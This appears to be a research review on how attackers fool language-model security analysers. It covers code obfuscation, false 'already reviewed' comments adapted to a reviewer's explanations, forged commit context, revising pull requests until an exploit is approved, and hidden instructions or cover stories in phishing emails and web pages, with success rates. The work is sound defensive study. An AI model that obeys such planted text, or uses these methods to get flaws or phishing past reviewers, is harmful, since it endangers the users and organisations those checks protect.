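| Virtualised | 74% | 5% | 5% |

After virtualisation, the model missed most of the flaws it had detected in C and C++ but hardly any of those in Solidity. The Solidity files may have been too short to hide a flaw in, averaging 35 lines compared with 256 for C and 172 for C++.

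Many of the code changes helped the models. Across all techniques, models lost a correct detection in 7.5 to 10.7 percent of cases, depending on the language, and gained one in 6.4 to 8.1 percent. For example, deleting comments or changing the spacing modestly improved the results of DeepSeek and OpenAI models on Python. Li and colleagues suggest that these changes removed misleading clues. Some of the gains and losses may also be arbitrary, since a small change in a prompt can reverse an uncertain answer.

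The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the code. If GPT-4o accidentally removed a flaw or left out the code around it, a model that reported nothing would have been correct, but the study would have counted a successful attack. This matters most for virtualisation, which is the hardest transformation to get right.

The results are very different under a looser standard that counts any reported flaw as a detection. Renaming then raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on C code from 39 to 80 percent. But every file in the test had a flaw, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. The false alarms reported by Böke and Torka suggest that at least part of this improvement came from flagging code indiscriminately.

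Models designed to reason at length before answering did better than ordinary models on the original code. In the Qwen and Llama families, however, they were more likely to miss after obfuscation what they had detected before it.

### Plain models and coding agents

A plain model answers from the text in its prompt. A coding agent can also open other files, search a project and run tools, so it could in principle check what obfuscated code does instead of guessing from its appearance. Li and colleagues tested two agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-Codex. Both agents found more flaws than the plain models in Solidity, C and C++ code, whether or not it was obfuscated. On Python, the plain DeepSeek models outperformed both agents on the files where obfuscation had hurt plain models most.

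The paper is inconsistent about whether obfuscation affected the agents less than plain models. In its detailed results, the agents lost very few detections, except with embedded assembly code in Solidity and virtualisation in C and C++. Its summary of the same experiment describes the effect on the two groups as "almost identical".

The design also favours the agents. The researchers chose 40 files on which obfuscation had changed the plain models' answers most, in either direction, so almost any other system would probably have looked steadier on them. The agents also used newer models than the plain ones tested.

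To separate the effect of the agent software from that of the model, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot. On Python, it did about as well there as on its own, and better than GPT-5 did in Copilot. The agents' advantage in this study therefore probably comes more from their models than from their tools.

### Comments that call the code safe

Unlike obfuscation, misleading comments leave the code itself unchanged and visible. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and added comments meant to hide it. For example, some comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code or that another system would block any attack. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the samples with and without comments in 9,366 runs.

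The false comments changed each model's detection rate by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With a sample of 100, a loss of a few points on a particular model remains possible, but a large effect is very unlikely. More elaborate comments, such as detailed records of invented reviews, were no more effective on the 30 samples where Thornton tried them.

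Thornton compares this with attacks on models that write code, where misleading comments have succeeded about 76 percent of the time. A comment can directly influence code the model hasn't written yet, but in a review it has to outweigh a flaw that the model can see.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got a far larger effect by adapting the comments. (Choi and colleagues' separate study of compiled malware has the same name.) They tested four systems on 125 null-pointer flaws, in which a program tries to use an address that may be empty, usually causing a crash. An attacking model read the system's explanation of why the code was vulnerable, then wrote a comment denying the assumption behind it. If that failed, it revised the comment in response to the next explanation. For comparison, the researchers also tried one fixed comment stating that the pointer was valid.

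| System | Underlying model | Flaws hidden by the fixed comment | Flaws hidden by adapted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100% |

The last column exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because the attacker could try up to 60 comments per flaw and needed only one to succeed. If a system's verdict varies a little between runs, some attempts will succeed by luck. Adaptation still helped a great deal in a fairer comparison that uses one short note per flaw. Across the four systems, the fixed note hid about 9 percent of the flaws, while a short note written in response to the system's explanation hid 32 percent at the first attempt.

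The successful comments mostly made claims about code that the system couldn't see, such as that every other part of the program guarantees a valid pointer. The system had already detected the danger but dismissed it because of the claim. Comments written as a step-by-step security analysis worked on 81.1 percent of the flaws, and invented reports from well-known analysis tools worked on 70 to 74 percent. Invented test results worked on only 46.4 percent. One system responded that passing tests might not cover every situation.

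VulTrial's design, a debate in which one agent looks for flaws and another defends the code, made the attack easier. In 30 percent of the successful attacks on it, the first agent still objected, but the defending agent won the argument by using the false comment.

Both studies found that fixed comments had small effects. Thornton excluded attackers who learn from the reviewer, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru used small or older models. Either difference could explain why their main results differ.

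### Author names, task wording and earlier verdicts

A reviewing model often receives information from outside the code, such as who wrote it or what another scanner concluded. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and varied this information. Their main test ran eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with a harmless counterpart.

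The prompt's framing influenced all eight models. The wording of the task had the largest average effect, at 33.2 percent, followed by an earlier verdict at 23.5 percent and the supposed author at 18.4 percent. Mistral Small 3's detection rate was 17.5 percentage points lower when the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer than when it named no author. Attributing the same code to a new junior developer raised the rate by 6 points. GPT-5.2, by contrast, caught more flaws when the prompt named the senior engineer or stated that an earlier scan had found the code safe.

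The context mainly changed how often the models flagged code and didn't make them any better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. When the detection rate rose, the false positive rate rose by nearly as much. In the tests of author names, 49 to 55 percent of the functions that the models flagged were vulnerable, about what guessing would achieve.

This helps explain why the study's results differ from Thornton's. The five commercial models in Thornton's test found 89 to 96 percent of the flaws without any comments, so they had strong evidence against a false claim. Shahriar and colleagues used much harder code, on which the models were close to guessing, and a hint can easily decide an uncertain judgement. Judgements about flaws that required reasoning about the program's behaviour were also 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to the context as those about flaws with a recognisable pattern.

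Shahriar and colleagues then forged commit information (the notes that accompany a code change) and an earlier scan report. In a simulated review system, this hid up to 97 percent of the flaws that the models had previously caught. That maximum depends on the system accepting a scan report from the person submitting the code. Changing the wording of the task had the largest average effect, but an outsider can't normally do this because the operator writes it.

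### When the reviewer explains its objections

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project through a pull request, which contains the new code and a description of it. If a reviewer rejects the change and explains why, the explanation can help an honest contributor fix the problem, but a malicious contributor can use it to find out what the reviewer has and hasn't noticed.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) studied misleading pull request descriptions, which influence a review without giving the model instructions. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), repeatedly revised descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems, while blunt, unrevised ones could make the reviewer more suspicious.

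Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, let the attacker revise the code as well. They used 159 publicly known vulnerabilities from 132 projects, and counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked against it. The reviewers were coding agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and could run the code. The attacker, another agent based on Sonnet 5, had at most five rounds.

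In one case, a reviewer rejected a file server because a faulty check let visitors read files in neighbouring folders. The attacker fixed the check but left another way to reach such files, through links inside the permitted folder. The reviewer tested the fix, found that it worked and approved the change without establishing that the server was safe.

This method succeeded on 33 of the 159 vulnerabilities (20.8 percent) with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer and on 25 (15.7 percent) with GPT-5.5. Revising only the description succeeded on 13 with Sonnet 5 and 2 with GPT-5.5. Adapting false comments to the reviewer's objections, an approach modelled on Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack, succeeded on only 2 with each reviewer.

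The result for comments helps explain the disagreement between Thornton and Wu and Nita-Rotaru. Gong and colleagues used only one style of comment, the step-by-step analysis, and made far fewer attempts, but in the earlier study that style had hidden about 37 percent of flaws at the first attempt. The reviewers therefore probably account for much of the difference. They used newer models, could run the code and could look at the rest of the project, so they could check claims that the earlier systems had to judge by their wording. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a newer model from that of better tools.

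The false comments may even have made the attack less effective. Sonnet 5 approved about ten of the vulnerable changes when they were first submitted with only a neutral description, but only two across all five rounds with the false comments. Separate runs can differ by chance, but Thornton's results also give no reason to expect such comments to help an attacker against a recent model.

The attacker needed no feedback for those ten approvals, nearly a third of its 33 successes. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by varying how much the attacker received. With only the verdict, it succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities. Adding the location of the problem raised this to 25, and adding the explanation raised it to 33. The increase from 19 to 33 was statistically significant, but neither step was significant alone. An operator could withhold explanations, though honest contributors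 need them to repair their code.

An attacker who could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer succeeded on 70 of the 159 (44.0 percent). In one of these cases, the attacker repaired part of the problem and falsely claimed that the repair covered the rest. The reviewer accepted this without tracing the code that would have disproved it. So false text that did little by itself was much more useful alongside a real but incomplete repair.

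In these tests, the researchers gave the attacker an unusual advantage, a working exploit it could use to check after each revision that the vulnerability was still there. This is realistic for someone who plants a flaw deliberately, but the results don't show how often careless programmers would get similar flaws approved.

### How far the results apply to malware

The results on virtualisation probably carry over to malware, because an analyser must understand what code does to find either a mistake or theft. But a malware analyser may have other evidence, such as a record of what the program did when it ran. Obfuscation can also be a reason for suspicion, although developers obfuscate legitimate software to protect it from copying. An analyser that treated all obfuscated code as malicious would raise false alarms like those in Böke and Torka's test.

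Large size also helps attackers who upload malicious npm packages. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, report that scrambled code uses up many tokens and that attackers bundle malicious code with harmless packages, so model-based detectors skip large files or miss the harmful part. Their tool removes irrelevant and misleading code before the model reads the rest. The vulnerability experiments hardly test this problem, and Li and colleagues, for instance, excluded files of more than 500 lines.

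False claims in comments are harder to compare between malware detection and vulnerability detection, because whether code is malicious depends on its purpose, while a missing check is a flaw whatever the author intended. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages, and traced their errors to the ambiguity between what code can do and what its author intends.

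Fixed comments had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Thornton's test of vulnerability detection, but Choi and colleagues' fixed cover story reversed most of the model's verdicts on Windows malware. The cover story explained what the model saw, whereas a false statement that someone has reviewed the code doesn't explain the flaw. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the form in which the model received the code. Thornton's result therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to malware.

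Cloudflare's experiment used malicious scripts and had mixed results, which depended partly on the language of the comments. Comments in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

The attacker's use of feedback is the least tested part of the comparison. A malware author who can see an analyser's explanations could remove the trait it flags and keep the harmful function, much as Gong and colleagues' attacker repaired one route and left another. Malware authors can also rewrite more freely, since they don't have to satisfy the maintainers of an existing project. But none of these experiments measured how often such revisions would get malware past an analyser, and a program that steals passwords must still contain or download the code that does it.

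## Phishing emails: embedded instructions, rewording and translation

Unlike malware, a phishing email doesn't need harmful code, only a request that somebody believes. Its author can change the tone, grammar, language and layout, and can add text that the recipient never sees. Security companies have found plenty of hidden text in real phishing emails since 2025, but in none of the best-documented cases did that text get an email past a language-model analyser. Experiments suggest that rewording an email may work better than hiding instructions in it.

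### Hidden text in real emails

Most emails contain HTML, the markup language of web pages, and a mail program displays only part of it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, lists four ways of hiding content that the email-security company Barracuda often sees: HTML comments, text that the styling makes invisible, data encoded in Base64 (a way of writing any data as ordinary letters and digits), and zero-width characters. Many emails also include a plain-text copy of the message for programs that can't display HTML. An analyser that receives the raw email may read both the hidden content and the plain-text copy.

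*Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes an August 2025 phishing email that falsely warned of an expiring Gmail password and had hidden text in its plain-text copy. The text contained instructions for extremely deep, repeated reasoning and at least ten internal perspectives. These would more likely have slowed an analyser down, or pushed it past a time limit, than directly produced a clean verdict. The researcher who found the text thought it was probably prompt injection but couldn't rule out meaningless filler or a false flag. Apostol doesn't mention any test of the text on a model.

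An email sent on 6 September 2025 had a much clearer purpose. It posed as an invoice from Booking.com, and SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that a hidden block of HTML told a language model to classify it as benign. The attacker also supplied a ready-made assessment that described the email as a routine billing notice from a business partner and rated its risk as low. This gave an innocent reason for the attachment, the most dangerous part of the email. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded another file with more text aimed at language models. StrongestLayer, the security company that analysed the email, is not reported to have found a filter that accepted it.

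Such open orders seem to be rare. Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime Security wrote in May 2026 that these orders made up less than 1 percent of cases, presumably of prompt injection in email. Attackers much more often hide harmless text copied from somewhere else. A fake warning about cloud storage contained the terms of an Adidas sale in zero-size type, and a fake health-insurance notice contained a scene from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

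The attacker presumably hoped that the two passages would make the whole message look more like a newsletter or a story sent to subscribers. Neither passage gives the model an order or explains anything suspicious in the email. Sublime flagged both emails, and its analyser described the story as irrelevant material meant to evade spam filters. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but could imagine a situation where it would. Wescott had seen a few dozen distinct examples in the week of the interview alone.

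Hidden filler is also much older than language models. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that used it. The article calls the technique effective against both traditional and AI-powered filters, but the figure counts attacks that Barracuda identified, so it doesn't show how many emails got through or how many attackers meant to fool language models. Filler may mislead a filter that weighs the words in a message more easily than it misleads a language model, which can recognise that a sale of running shoes has nothing to do with cloud storage.

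The same uncertainty applies to a phishing attachment padded with a very large comment, described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks. Attackers usually pad files to exceed the size limit for antivirus scanning, but that explanation did not quite fit this sample. Context flooding is another possible reason, though the padding alone is not enough to confirm it.

In June 2026, Sublime reported a case that it considered closer to the prompt injections that researchers demonstrate. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes an email with a link to a fake login page. Below the phishing request and a long blank space, small grey text imitated data about the tabs open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Part of this text was in the first person, as if an AI assistant were describing its own rules, including a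 rule to ignore embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted an analyser to treat these sentences as its own reasoning and overlook the request, which would be a form of role confusion.

However, the text contains no request for a clean verdict, and Scholten and Filar acknowledge that the fake data might have been a tracking token instead. The passage also begins with a remark about old HTML editors that reads like a request to a writing assistant, so the attacker may have used an assistant in Edge to prepare the email and pasted part of its prompt by mistake. Sublime's analyser flagged this email too.

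Microsoft (2026) found a much larger case in which an apparent sign of prompt injection had another explanation. It searched its customers' email for Unicode "tag" characters, which mirror the English alphabet but are invisible in most programs. Security researchers had shown that these characters could carry hidden instructions to a model. Microsoft had to exclude from the search the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately use the same characters.

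The number of matching messages then jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and remained high on weekdays for about three months. In the messages Microsoft sampled, the attackers had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the whole word would miss it. The sampled messages contained no hidden instructions. Microsoft's other defences, such as sender reputation checks, flagged more than 99 percent of the messages without relying on these characters. Counting every message with these characters as an attempt to instruct a model could have produced millions of false positives.

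### Text for assistants that read the inbox

Some attackers did use tag characters for instructions later that year. In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime observed on 22 October. The emails demanded about $88,000, mostly from financial controllers, and offered a 10 percent discount that would soon expire. The hidden instruction was addressed to AI agents that summarise email or act on it.

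Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* distinguishes attacks that try to make an agent do something, such as forward mail, from attacks that try to change a security verdict. An assistant that summarises an inbox normally gives no verdict, and it may see an email only after the phishing filter has let it through. A successful attack on an assistant therefore doesn't show that the same hidden text would also change the filter's verdict.

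In Barracuda's example from October 2026, the email came from a public-sector domain, had the same address in its "From" and "To" fields and carried a trusted spam score. According to Mascellino, the domain and the score helped it get past filters that rely on reputation. The hidden text could then have made an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent to someone who had overlooked it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. More than a year earlier, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails that were also aimed at assistants.

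In a laboratory test, researchers at the security company Forcepoint used hidden text in an email to make a model's summary contradict the visible message. The text was white and had zero size, so it was invisible in Outlook but still reached the model. The researchers had deliberately left out the recommended safeguards, and the model's only task was to summarise, so the test provides little evidence about how a phishing detection product would respond.

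### Rewording the email

A paraphrase attack rewords the visible text of an email, so it needs no hidden text. Older attacks on trained classifiers often replace single words with synonyms, but a language model can rewrite an entire message in seconds.

Rewording can remove the misspellings, faulty grammar and most of the threatening tone from a phishing email. In an invented example, "Dear costumer, you mailbox is FULL, verify you password today or we delete all!!" becomes "Your mailbox has reached its storage limit, so please confirm your password today to keep your messages." Both versions ask for the same password, but the second could pass for a notice from an IT department.

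Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested such rewording on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. The models first classified 1,000 phishing and 1,000 harmless emails from a public collection, and were right on 95, 94 and 88 percent of them respectively. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite 200 of the phishing emails that all three models had caught, using professional language and better grammar but keeping every request. After removing refusals and damaged texts, they had 189 emails. The table shows the main results of their attacks and each model's false alarms on a separate set of English emails.

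| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded emails missed, out of 189 | 8 (4.2%) | 24 (12.7%) | 0 |
| Reworded emails with an added instruction missed, out of 1,134 | 13 (1.1%) | 33 (2.9%) | 18 (1.6%) |
| Original phishing emails with an added instruction missed, out of 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) | 13 (1.3%) | 123 (12.3%) |
| Harmless English emails flagged, out of 170 | 17 (10.0%) | 4 (2.4%) | 41 (24.1%) |

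Rewording clearly caused Claude to miss some emails. Only one of its 24 misses is likely to be ordinary variation between runs, because Claude caught all 189 original emails during selection and missed one when it read them again. Grok-3 missed none, but with 189 emails its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

Grok-3's perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to flag emails in general. It flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless English emails, ten times as many as Claude, which missed the most reworded phishing. Three models are too few to establish whether models that catch more reworded phishing generally raise more false alarms.

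The operator's analysis prompt may have made rewording more effective. In the main baseline test, Hasan and colleagues told the models to look for five things: an urgent or manipulative tone, suspicious links or senders, requests for sensitive information, faulty grammar or style, and a lack of professional structure. In their rewriting prompt, they asked for better grammar and business language, which directly targeted the last two signs and could easily soften the first. The links and the request for information remained. If the analysis prompt had emphasized what the email asked the reader to do, the models might have missed fewer of the rewritten emails. The researchers didn't test this, because they didn't compare different analysis prompts on the reworded emails.

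The paper also does not mention anyone checking that the rewritten emails still made the same request as clearly as before. GPT-4o may have softened some of them too much, in which case a model's failure to flag them would be a smaller mistake than the figures imply. On the other hand, the researchers used only emails that all three models had caught, which were probably easier to detect than average. Emails that a model only just recognised as phishing might be much easier to hide by rewording.

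Criminals already send polished emails in large numbers. Microsoft (2026) describes a fraud campaign of more than a million emails whose templates showed several signs of generative AI. The senders posed as chief executives and asked their companies' accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000, attaching a fabricated invoice and a forwarded conversation. Looking for bad grammar would have done little to detect such a campaign. AI-written emails can have other recognisable features, such as the matching background colours, rounded boxes and coloured buttons that Bertiger and Wescott mention, but legitimate senders who use the same tools will produce these too.

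A working email filter would usually have more evidence than the models in this experiment. Hasan and colleagues assumed that the analyser couldn't verify the sender's identity. A company's mail system can check whether a server is authorised to send for a domain and whether the sender has written before, and rewording the email doesn't affect either check.

### Whether the added instructions worked

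Hasan and colleagues also added text that told the models to call an email safe. They wrote six versions, including a direct order, a false message from a supervisor and a claim that security systems had verified the source. They added each version to each of the 189 reworded emails, which produced the 1,134 cases in the table. The models missed between 1.1 and 2.9 percent of them.

Those percentages don't measure the success rate of the instructions, because the emails had already been reworded. Without an instruction, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 189 emails and Claude missed 24. With an instruction added, GPT-4o missed about two on average and Claude missed between five and six. The attacker would have done better against these two models without the instruction. The models may have treated the added text as a sign of phishing, much as Check Point's system recognised the instruction in Skynet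 as an attack.

Only Grok-3 missed more emails with the instructions than without them, and the difference is weak evidence of an effect. If its true miss rate were 1.6 percent with or without the instructions, it would still miss none of 189 reworded emails about one time in twenty.

In a separate test, Hasan and colleagues added only the direct order to the 1,000 original phishing emails. Grok-3 missed 12.3 percent of these, GPT-4o 4.2 percent and Claude 1.3 percent. The researchers call these figures attack success rates, but each is 100 percent minus the model's accuracy, so it includes any emails the model would have missed without the order. They don't report how many there were.

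Without the embedded instruction, Grok-3 made about 240 mistakes on the 2,000 emails, GPT-4o about 100 and Claude about 120. The study doesn't separate these into missed phishing emails and false alarms. With the instruction, Grok-3 missed 123 phishing emails, GPT-4o 42 and Claude 13, all fewer than their total mistakes without it. The instruction might therefore have had no effect, or might even have helped the models detect phishing.

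Grok-3's results on the reworded emails make it less likely that the order had a large effect. If the order had reversed 12.3 percent of verdicts, it alone should have made Grok-3 miss about 23 of the 189 reworded emails. Grok-3 missed only 18 across all six instructions combined. The comparison isn't exact, since all three models had caught the original versions of those 189 emails, but it suggests that Grok-3 would have missed many of the 123 emails even without the order.

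The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10 to 40 percent, a range that matches none of its attack tables. The paper also reports that the instructions caused no extra false alarms, but none were possible because the attacked sets contained only phishing emails.

All six texts named the verdict the attacker wanted, and none explained a particular suspicious feature of the email it was added to, so none of this shows how well a better cover story could work. The fake assessment in the Booking.com email came closer to such an explanation, and Choi and colleagues' results on Windows malware suggest that a fitting explanation can work where an order fails. Hasan and colleagues report only a combined result for the six texts, so the false claims may have worked better or worse than the orders.

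### Translation and false alarms

The translation test used 170 harmless and 9 phishing emails translated from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Translation made all three models flag more of the harmless emails as phishing.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Bangla | 12.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% |
| Chinese | 14.1% | 17.1% | 44.7% |
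| Hindi | 14.1% | 24.7% | 41.2% |

Claude's false positive rate rose from 2.4 percent (4 harmless emails) to an average of 24.1 percent (about 41). In Bangla, 52 of the 61 emails it flagged were harmless. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only five to seven more emails per language, which could easily be chance.

Translation did not appear to help attackers get emails through in this test. Each model caught eight or nine of the nine phishing emails in every language, and Claude caught one more in each translation than in English. But nine emails are far too few to establish whether translation helps. A single missed email changes the measured rate by 11 percentage points, and even a model that caught all nine could have a true miss rate of up to about a third.

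More false alarms can still help an attacker indirectly. If most of the Bangla emails the analyser flags are harmless, a security team might switch it off for that language, and the attacker could then send ordinary phishing emails in Bangla.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that all the models have fundamental limitations in other languages. The results may instead reflect the use of translated emails. A message written for an American office can sound stilted in Bangla and may mention companies and customs that look out of place. If the models treat awkward language as a sign of phishing, translation could add the cue that polished rewording removes. Separating these explanations would require testing the models on harmless emails that native speakers wrote in each language.

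### Newer models, other prompts and repeated attempts

The three models are old by late 2026, and the results may not hold for their successors. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, a study from March 2026, tested several leading models on polished phishing emails written by a language model. It reports that the models failed in more than 97 percent of cases under the worst operator instructions. For comparison, it cites simulations in which about 9 to 20 percent of people fell for phishing.

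The 97 percent failure rate is much higher than the rate in Hasan and colleagues' rewording test, but the results don't conflict, because the researchers searched for operator's prompts that made the models fail. An outside attacker normally can't change the operator's prompt, so the figure is best read as a warning to operators that a badly chosen prompt can do more damage than anything in the email.

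Hasan and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind. On a set in which a tenth of the emails were phishing, they compared the prompt listing five warning signs with a short one with none. With the long prompt, Grok-3 caught 97.5 percent of the phishing emails, but only 34 percent of the emails it flagged were phishing. With the short prompt, 71 percent of the emails it flagged were phishing, but it caught only 65 percent of the phishing emails. GPT-4o did better on both measures with the short prompt. The set contained only 20 phishing emails, so these figures are rough, but they show that a model's results may not hold under another operator's prompt.

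Repeated attempts could matter more than the choice of model. Hasan and colleagues gave the attacker one rewording per email, but a real attacker can send twenty. If each had an independent 4.2 percent chance of passing GPT-4o, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one passed. Some requests are suspicious in any wording, so the attempts wouldn't be independent, and an attacker without feedback would probably do worse. An attacker who could see which versions arrived, for instance by sending them to a mailbox protected by the same product, might do better. Feedback had a large effect in Gong and colleagues' tests of code reviewers, but we can't use those results to estimate its effect for email.

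Once one version passes, the attacker can send it to thousands of people. If all the copies are nearly identical, the analyser may stop almost all of them or almost none, so a miss rate of 4.2 percent doesn't mean that about 42 emails will get through from every campaign of 1,000. Larger tests would need to measure how many attempts an attacker needs to find a wording that passes, and whether that wording keeps passing on repeated analysis.

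Phishing emails usually lead to a web page, where the attacker has more room for text that a visitor won't notice. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested instructions hidden in such pages and found that even leading models remained vulnerable.

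## Phishing websites: text the visitor does not see

A phishing page must convince visitors that it belongs to a bank or an online service, while also keeping a language-model analyser from reporting it as phishing. These aims can conflict. A claim that the page is part of a security course might prevent a report, but it would also warn visitors not to enter their passwords. Malware authors rarely have this problem because victims don't read the strings inside a program, but a phishing attacker has to put such text where a model will read it and visitors won't notice it.

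Koide, Nakano and Chiba call this difference "perceptual asymmetry". In *Clouding the Mirror*, first released in February 2026, they hid 25 messages in imitations of well-known login pages and measured how often four models still recognised the pages as phishing.

### Where the text can hide

A web page analyser typically receives the page's HTML source, a screenshot and the address. A visitor sees only what the browser displays and focuses on part of it.

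| Place | What a visitor notices | How the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Title and metadata | At most the start of the title, in the browser tab | Source |
| Comments in the HTML or in scripts | Nothing | Source |
| Elements hidden by the page's styling | Nothing | Source |
| Faint or tiny print | Probably nothing, unless the visitor selects the text | Source and screenshot |
| Faint or tiny text inside images | Probably nothing | Screenshot |
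| Web address | Little, since few people inspect it | Address |

People would plausibly overlook text in almost the same colour as the background, or a tiny line below the copyright notice, but Koide and colleagues tested only models and did not check whether people notice such text.

A web server can also send text in the headers that precede a page, which are lines of technical information that browsers don't display. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found more than 5,400 instructions to AI systems in headers (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). Such text can affect only an analyser that passes the headers to its model.

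### Five kinds of message

Koide and colleagues sorted their 25 messages by intended effect. Five were cover stories that presented the page as university research, security training, a security company's demonstration, an authorised attack exercise or a web designer's test. Eight asked the model to change its role, for instance to answer like an elderly person unfamiliar with computers, a lottery winner or a weak AI model. Four tried to trigger a refusal by raising subjects such as weapons and suicide, a method also found in malware.

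The remaining messages targeted the form of the answer. Five were requests for a different format or language, meant to keep the software around the model from reading the verdict. Three were requests for bulky output, such as a full copy of the page's source. The researchers call this flooding, but it differs from context flooding, where the attacker fills the model's input. Here the attacker's text is short, and the model's answer becomes long or unusable.

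One message told the model to answer as a police dog. GPT-5 wrote a bark where the software expected "true" or "false", then correctly explained, still in character, that the address did not belong to Microsoft and that the page was probably stealing passwords. The explanation would have warned a person, but a program checking for "true" or "false" would have found neither.

### The test on 2,000 pages

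The researchers made one template for each of ten brands that phishers often imitate, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They tried each of the 25 messages in eight positions on every template, with one message per page, which produced 2,000 pages. Every page had an address of random letters, a strong sign that it did not belong to the brand.

Without any messages, all four models identified the templates as phishing in each of five trials, so the added text probably caused nearly all of the later failures. Koide and colleagues counted any answer other than a valid "phishing" verdict, including refusals, errors and malformed output, as a success for the attacker.

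They used two ordinary prompts. In the simple one, they asked the model little more than whether the page was a phishing site. In the detailed one, which was based on an earlier detector, they told it to check the page's domain, appearance and source, and described common tricks.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 797 (39.9%) | 1,302 (65.1%) | 1,693 (84.7%) | 1,293 (64.7%) |
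| Detailed | 201 (10.1%) | 1,524 (76.2%) | 1,512 (75.6%) | 1,107 (55.4%) |

These averages depend heavily on the choice of messages. The brand made little difference, so the 2,000 pages amount to roughly 200 combinations of message and position, repeated ten times. A set of messages with more cover stories and fewer refusal triggers would have produced higher rates on GPT-5. The experiment also included no harmless pages, so it can't show whether a model that resisted the messages would raise many false alarms.

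OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2,000-page test on them.

### Why more detail helped GPT-5 and hurt Grok

The detailed prompt reduced the attacker's successes on GPT-5 by three quarters. Koide and colleagues think a set procedure helped the model prioritize the operator's instructions over text on the page. On Grok 4 Fast, the same prompt gave the attacker 222 more successes. The researchers suggest the longer instructions confused this model about where its task ended, so it treated the attacker's message as part of the task.

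The results for different messages fit that explanation. A model that mistakes page text for its own instructions should carry out more of the requests in that text. Cover stories worked against Grok on about 389 of 400 pages with the simple prompt and 399 with the detailed one, so they account for only ten of the additional successes. The other 212 came from the remaining messages, nearly all of which ask the model to do something.

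However, the researchers did not test this explanation, and the models also differ in that GPT-5 reasons before answering, while the version of Grok 4 Fast used in the study does not. In the paper's sample answers, the verdict comes before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason first might have to commit to a verdict before carrying out any of the checks in the detailed prompt. This could explain why Grok didn't benefit from the checks, but not why it did worse.

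An operator can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will protect another. Someone who developed the detailed prompt on GPT-5 and then switched to Grok 4 Fast to save money would have been better off with the simple question, at least against this set of messages.

### Why cover stories worked best

The following counts for GPT-5 with the simple prompt come from the published percentages.

| Message | Pages | Successful attacks |
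|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 400 | 233 (58.3%) |
| Change of role | 640 | 228 (35.6%) |
| Refusal trigger | 320 | 51 (15.9%) |
| Different format or bulky output | 640 | 285 (44.5%) |

The last row combines two of the researchers' categories because the separate figures are inconsistent. The researchers list three messages that demand bulky output, so that category should contain 240 pages, but no whole number of successes out of 240 gives the published rate of 42.8 percent. The rate fits 171 out of 400, so they may have classified some messages differently in the analysis.

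Cover stories were even more effective on other models, succeeding on 97.3 percent of pages with Grok 4 Fast and the simple prompt, and on 94.3 percent with Llama 4 and the detailed prompt.

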